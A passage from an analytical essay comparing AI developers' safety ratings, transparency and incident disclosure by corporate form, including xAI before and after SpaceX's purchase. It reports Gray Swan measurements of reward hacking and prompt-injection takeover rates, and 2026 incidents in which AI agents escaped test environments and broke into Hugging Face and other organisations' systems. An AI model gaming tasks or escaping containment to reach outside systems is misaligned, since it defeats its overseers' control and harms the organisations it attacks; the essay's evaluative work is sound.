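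The framework scores look similar if xAI counts as separate, as it was when Stelling and colleagues assessed it. The six developers inside larger companies average 17 per cent and range from 10 to 21. The six separate ones average 21 per cent and range from 8 to 34. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the separate developers' average falls to 15 per cent.

In both ratings, the highest- and lowest-rated developers are separate companies, and the larger corporations fall between them. A plausible reason is that a large corporation's lawyers and compliance staff make sure it publishes something respectable but resist firm promises that someone could later hold against it.

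Among American-owned developers, those inside larger companies score much lower on the index. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI average 1.33, while the two separate companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, average 2.47. But even if corporate form made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance of the two separate companies taking the top two of the five places.

### The governance grades

The index shows almost no difference in governance, the area where corporate form ought to matter most. Converted to points, the governance grades average about 0.9 for the embedded developers and 1.0 for the separate ones. The framework scores for governance differ more, at 19 per cent for embedded developers and 26 per cent for separate ones. Part of that gap comes from G42, an Emirati technology group. SaferAI, which produced the scores, had helped to write G42's framework.

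One of the four indicators behind the index's governance grade is the company's structure and legal mandate, so Anthropic's B partly reflects its trust and public benefit purpose. Using that grade as evidence that such arrangements make a company safer would be circular.

The companies differed on the other three indicators, which concern whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, though Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed some details through the survey or related policies. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not followed their policies.

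The reviewers found weak authority over releases in both groups. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, and neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had made clear who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had documented a role similar to executive risk officer.

Both standalone developers and those inside larger companies have retreated from promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and OpenAI in the first group, and Google DeepMind and Meta in the second, as having weakened or dropped such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

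### What the ratings leave out

The two ratings are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. They still disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI rates Meta's framework slightly higher because it sets out specific threat scenarios, while Google's relies more on discretionary wording. The institute's index puts Google DeepMind well ahead because it also counts research, testing and other practices.

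Sneha Revanur, one of the index's seven reviewers, founded Encode, which signed the May letter warning SpaceX's investors about xAI. Her view of xAI may be sound, and the final grades average several reviewers' assessments. But the institute does not publish individual grades, so readers cannot check how much xAI's score would change without hers.

*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) warns that a good score for governance or disclosure does not show how a model will behave in use. The security company Gray Swan has since tested models' behaviour directly, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of its tests covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task.

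OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The separate companies' models did much better on this measure than those from developers inside larger companies.

Google did best on another test, which measured how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it read. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models did nearly as well. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also from Google's lighter product line, so its reward-hacking result may be a poor guide to how Google's strongest model behaves.

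Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Even so, it would be better if someone with no role at OpenAI repeated the test in which OpenAI came first.

### Who publishes test results

Outsiders can't judge a release decision without seeing the tests behind it. In the first half of 2025, several developers released important models without the usual documents, and not all of these developers were part of larger companies.

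Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a summary of a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Delays in publishing the card and the full technical report led British lawmakers to ask whether Google had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. xAI, then separate from SpaceX, released Grok 4 in July without a safety report.

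In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety testing. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Anthropic published a system card with each of its main Claude releases that year. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that only three of seven developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities.

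*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked at disclosure more broadly, including where developers get their data and how they monitor models after release. The 13 companies scored 41 on average, down 17 points in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored highest, with 95.

IBM is open about its models, which shows that a developer can be open inside a large listed corporation. IBM's customers are mostly businesses, which may want to know exactly what they are buying. Of the six companies scored on openness every year since 2023, AI21 Labs, a small separate company, now ranks first, OpenAI second to last, and Meta last.

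Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI prepared their own reports for its transparency index, while the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic leads the safety ratings but was less cooperative with this index than Google, Meta and Amazon.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers that aren't part of larger companies, kept publishing system cards in 2026. Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2 within days of the model's release in November, judging by Zvi's *AI #195*.

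The record of developers inside larger companies is more mixed. By June, the institute's reviewers thought Google DeepMind's model cards were less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic but much better than most others. Meta had done more internal and external testing than before, though it left out tests of manipulation. xAI's published results had what one reviewer called "gaping holes", such as a lack of data on whether Grok could speed up AI research.

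SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September with safety upgrades, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). It is unclear what test results came with the release, or how much Google and Meta published about Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Spark 1.1 at launch. An announced upgrade is of little use to outsiders unless they can compare the model's behavior before and after it.

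Even the best of these documents omit a lot. No developer in the index had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much AI help increases people's ability to cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. No other company disclosed this timing, so OpenAI may look worse by comparison.

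Some of the caution in 2026 also came from the US government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because American officials wanted to assess its capabilities. Officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A slow release by a standalone company is therefore not always evidence that the company chose to be careful.

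### Candour after incidents

Several times in 2026, AI models got out of their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The time a company takes to discover such an incident shows how well it monitors its models, but the time it then takes to disclose the incident is a better measure of its candour.

The dates for OpenAI come from its August technical report on the Hugging Face attack and from September reports by the Associated Press and Press Trust of India. The Anthropic dates come from a July report by Anadolu Agency and a September report by Reuters.

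| Developer | Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, without OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Agents probed American government websites | Summer | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
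| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | A fourth hacking incident | Unclear | Unclear | About 9 September | Anthropic |

The Hugging Face attack was the worst monitoring failure. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI was more open afterwards. It published a full account in August, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day.

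Anthropic disclosed the breaches before the press reported them, but up to about three months after the first one. The disclosure was prompt if Anthropic discovered the breaches in late July, but if it had known since spring, it withheld the information from the affected public for months.

Models from Google and Meta also reached outside systems during tests in 2026. These incidents can't yet show whether developers inside larger companies are less candid, because it is unclear when either company found out and whether the company or the press made it public first. A large parent is under less pressure to tell investors about such an incident, but a separate developer has more to lose if it alarms customers.

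Comparing companies' safety by counting disclosed incidents would be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic may have disclosed more incidents because they give their agents harder hacking tests or search more thoroughly for escapes, and a company that never checked its logs would have none to disclose.

### xAI before and after the merger

Comparing xAI before and after SpaceX bought it avoids some of these problems, because the founder and the product stay the same. The baseline is the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the last before the purchase.

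| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Rank | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | D | D− |
| Safety framework | D+ | D |
| Governance | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |
| Company survey | Answered | Not answered |

xAI lost 0.52 points, while the seven other companies graded both times lost 0.11 on average. But DeepSeek lost 0.55 points without merging with anyone, so a loss as large as xAI's can have causes other than a merger.

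The dates further weaken the comparison. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, according to its full report, so the next edition covered about seven months. The merger came almost three months into that period, and Grok's sexualised images spread in the months before SpaceX took over. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, neither of which was likely to help xAI.

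xAI did not answer the survey, which may explain part of the fall, because answering is one of the indicators for information sharing. The institute sent the survey on 20 April, three days before Reuters reported on SpaceX's draft prospectus. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to avoid voluntary statements, so the merger and the planned listing may have made xAI less forthcoming. But Anthropic, which was also preparing an offering that spring, answered the survey.

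xAI's safety framework had already become weaker before the merger. Stelling and colleagues note that an early draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The final version did set a limit on dishonesty, but a lax one. xAI would accept a release if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on a standard test.

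xAI's publication practices improved after the criticism over Grok 4. It released model cards alongside Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November. It also updated its framework before the summer edition of the index, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The reviewers still found no procedure linking a failed threshold to a release decision.

Only outside testing seems to have improved since February. By May 2026, xAI had an expanded agreement that let the American government test its models before release. Such testing could matter more than any of the grades, because officials can examine a model itself instead of what the company writes about it. But the government was seeking similar access to other developers' models, so SpaceX may deserve little credit.

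The index's evidence also ended nine days before SpaceX went public, so it can't show whether public shareholders, quarterly reports or the threat of lawsuits over misleading statements have changed anything at xAI. Gray Swan tested a Grok model released after the listing, but its published results include no earlier Grok model for comparison.

### Other explanations

Founders' concern about AI explains the ratings at least as well as corporate form does. People who were worried about powerful AI helped to found the top three developers on the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has kept much of its safety research tradition through 12 years inside a large corporation. However, this explanation is easy to propose after seeing the ranking, and it doesn't fit xAI, which is outside the top three even though Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded it.

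It is hard to use xAI to test how corporate structure affects safety, mainly because Musk could overrule its safety staff both before and after the merger. A change in its safety record would be much stronger evidence if xAI had joined a company with an independent board and a different chief executive.

A developer's position in the market may matter too. The three developers that lead the index also make some of the strongest models. They have money for testing and face more scrutiny, and customers and governments ask them for evidence of safety. A developer trying to catch up has more reason to release early, whether or not it has a parent company.

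Competition could also explain why companies of every corporate form have retreated from their promises. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a developer founded for safety faces pressure to act like a profit maximiser, because it needs investors' money to stay at the frontier. This argument fits Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge as well as it fits Google's and Meta's retreats from their promises.

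Country also affects the comparison, since three of the five separate developers on the index are Chinese or French, and all three score below 1. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law because Chinese companies tend to answer to regulators instead of publishing voluntary frameworks. Their low scores may partly reflect where they disclose information, and those scores lower the average for separate developers.

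Finally, both ratings rely heavily on what companies publish. A developer will score badly if it tests carefully but publishes little, and may score well if it publishes good policies but ignores them. This could help or hurt developers inside larger companies. Alphabet has more staff to write documents than a startup does, but also more lawyers who might prefer not to publish them.
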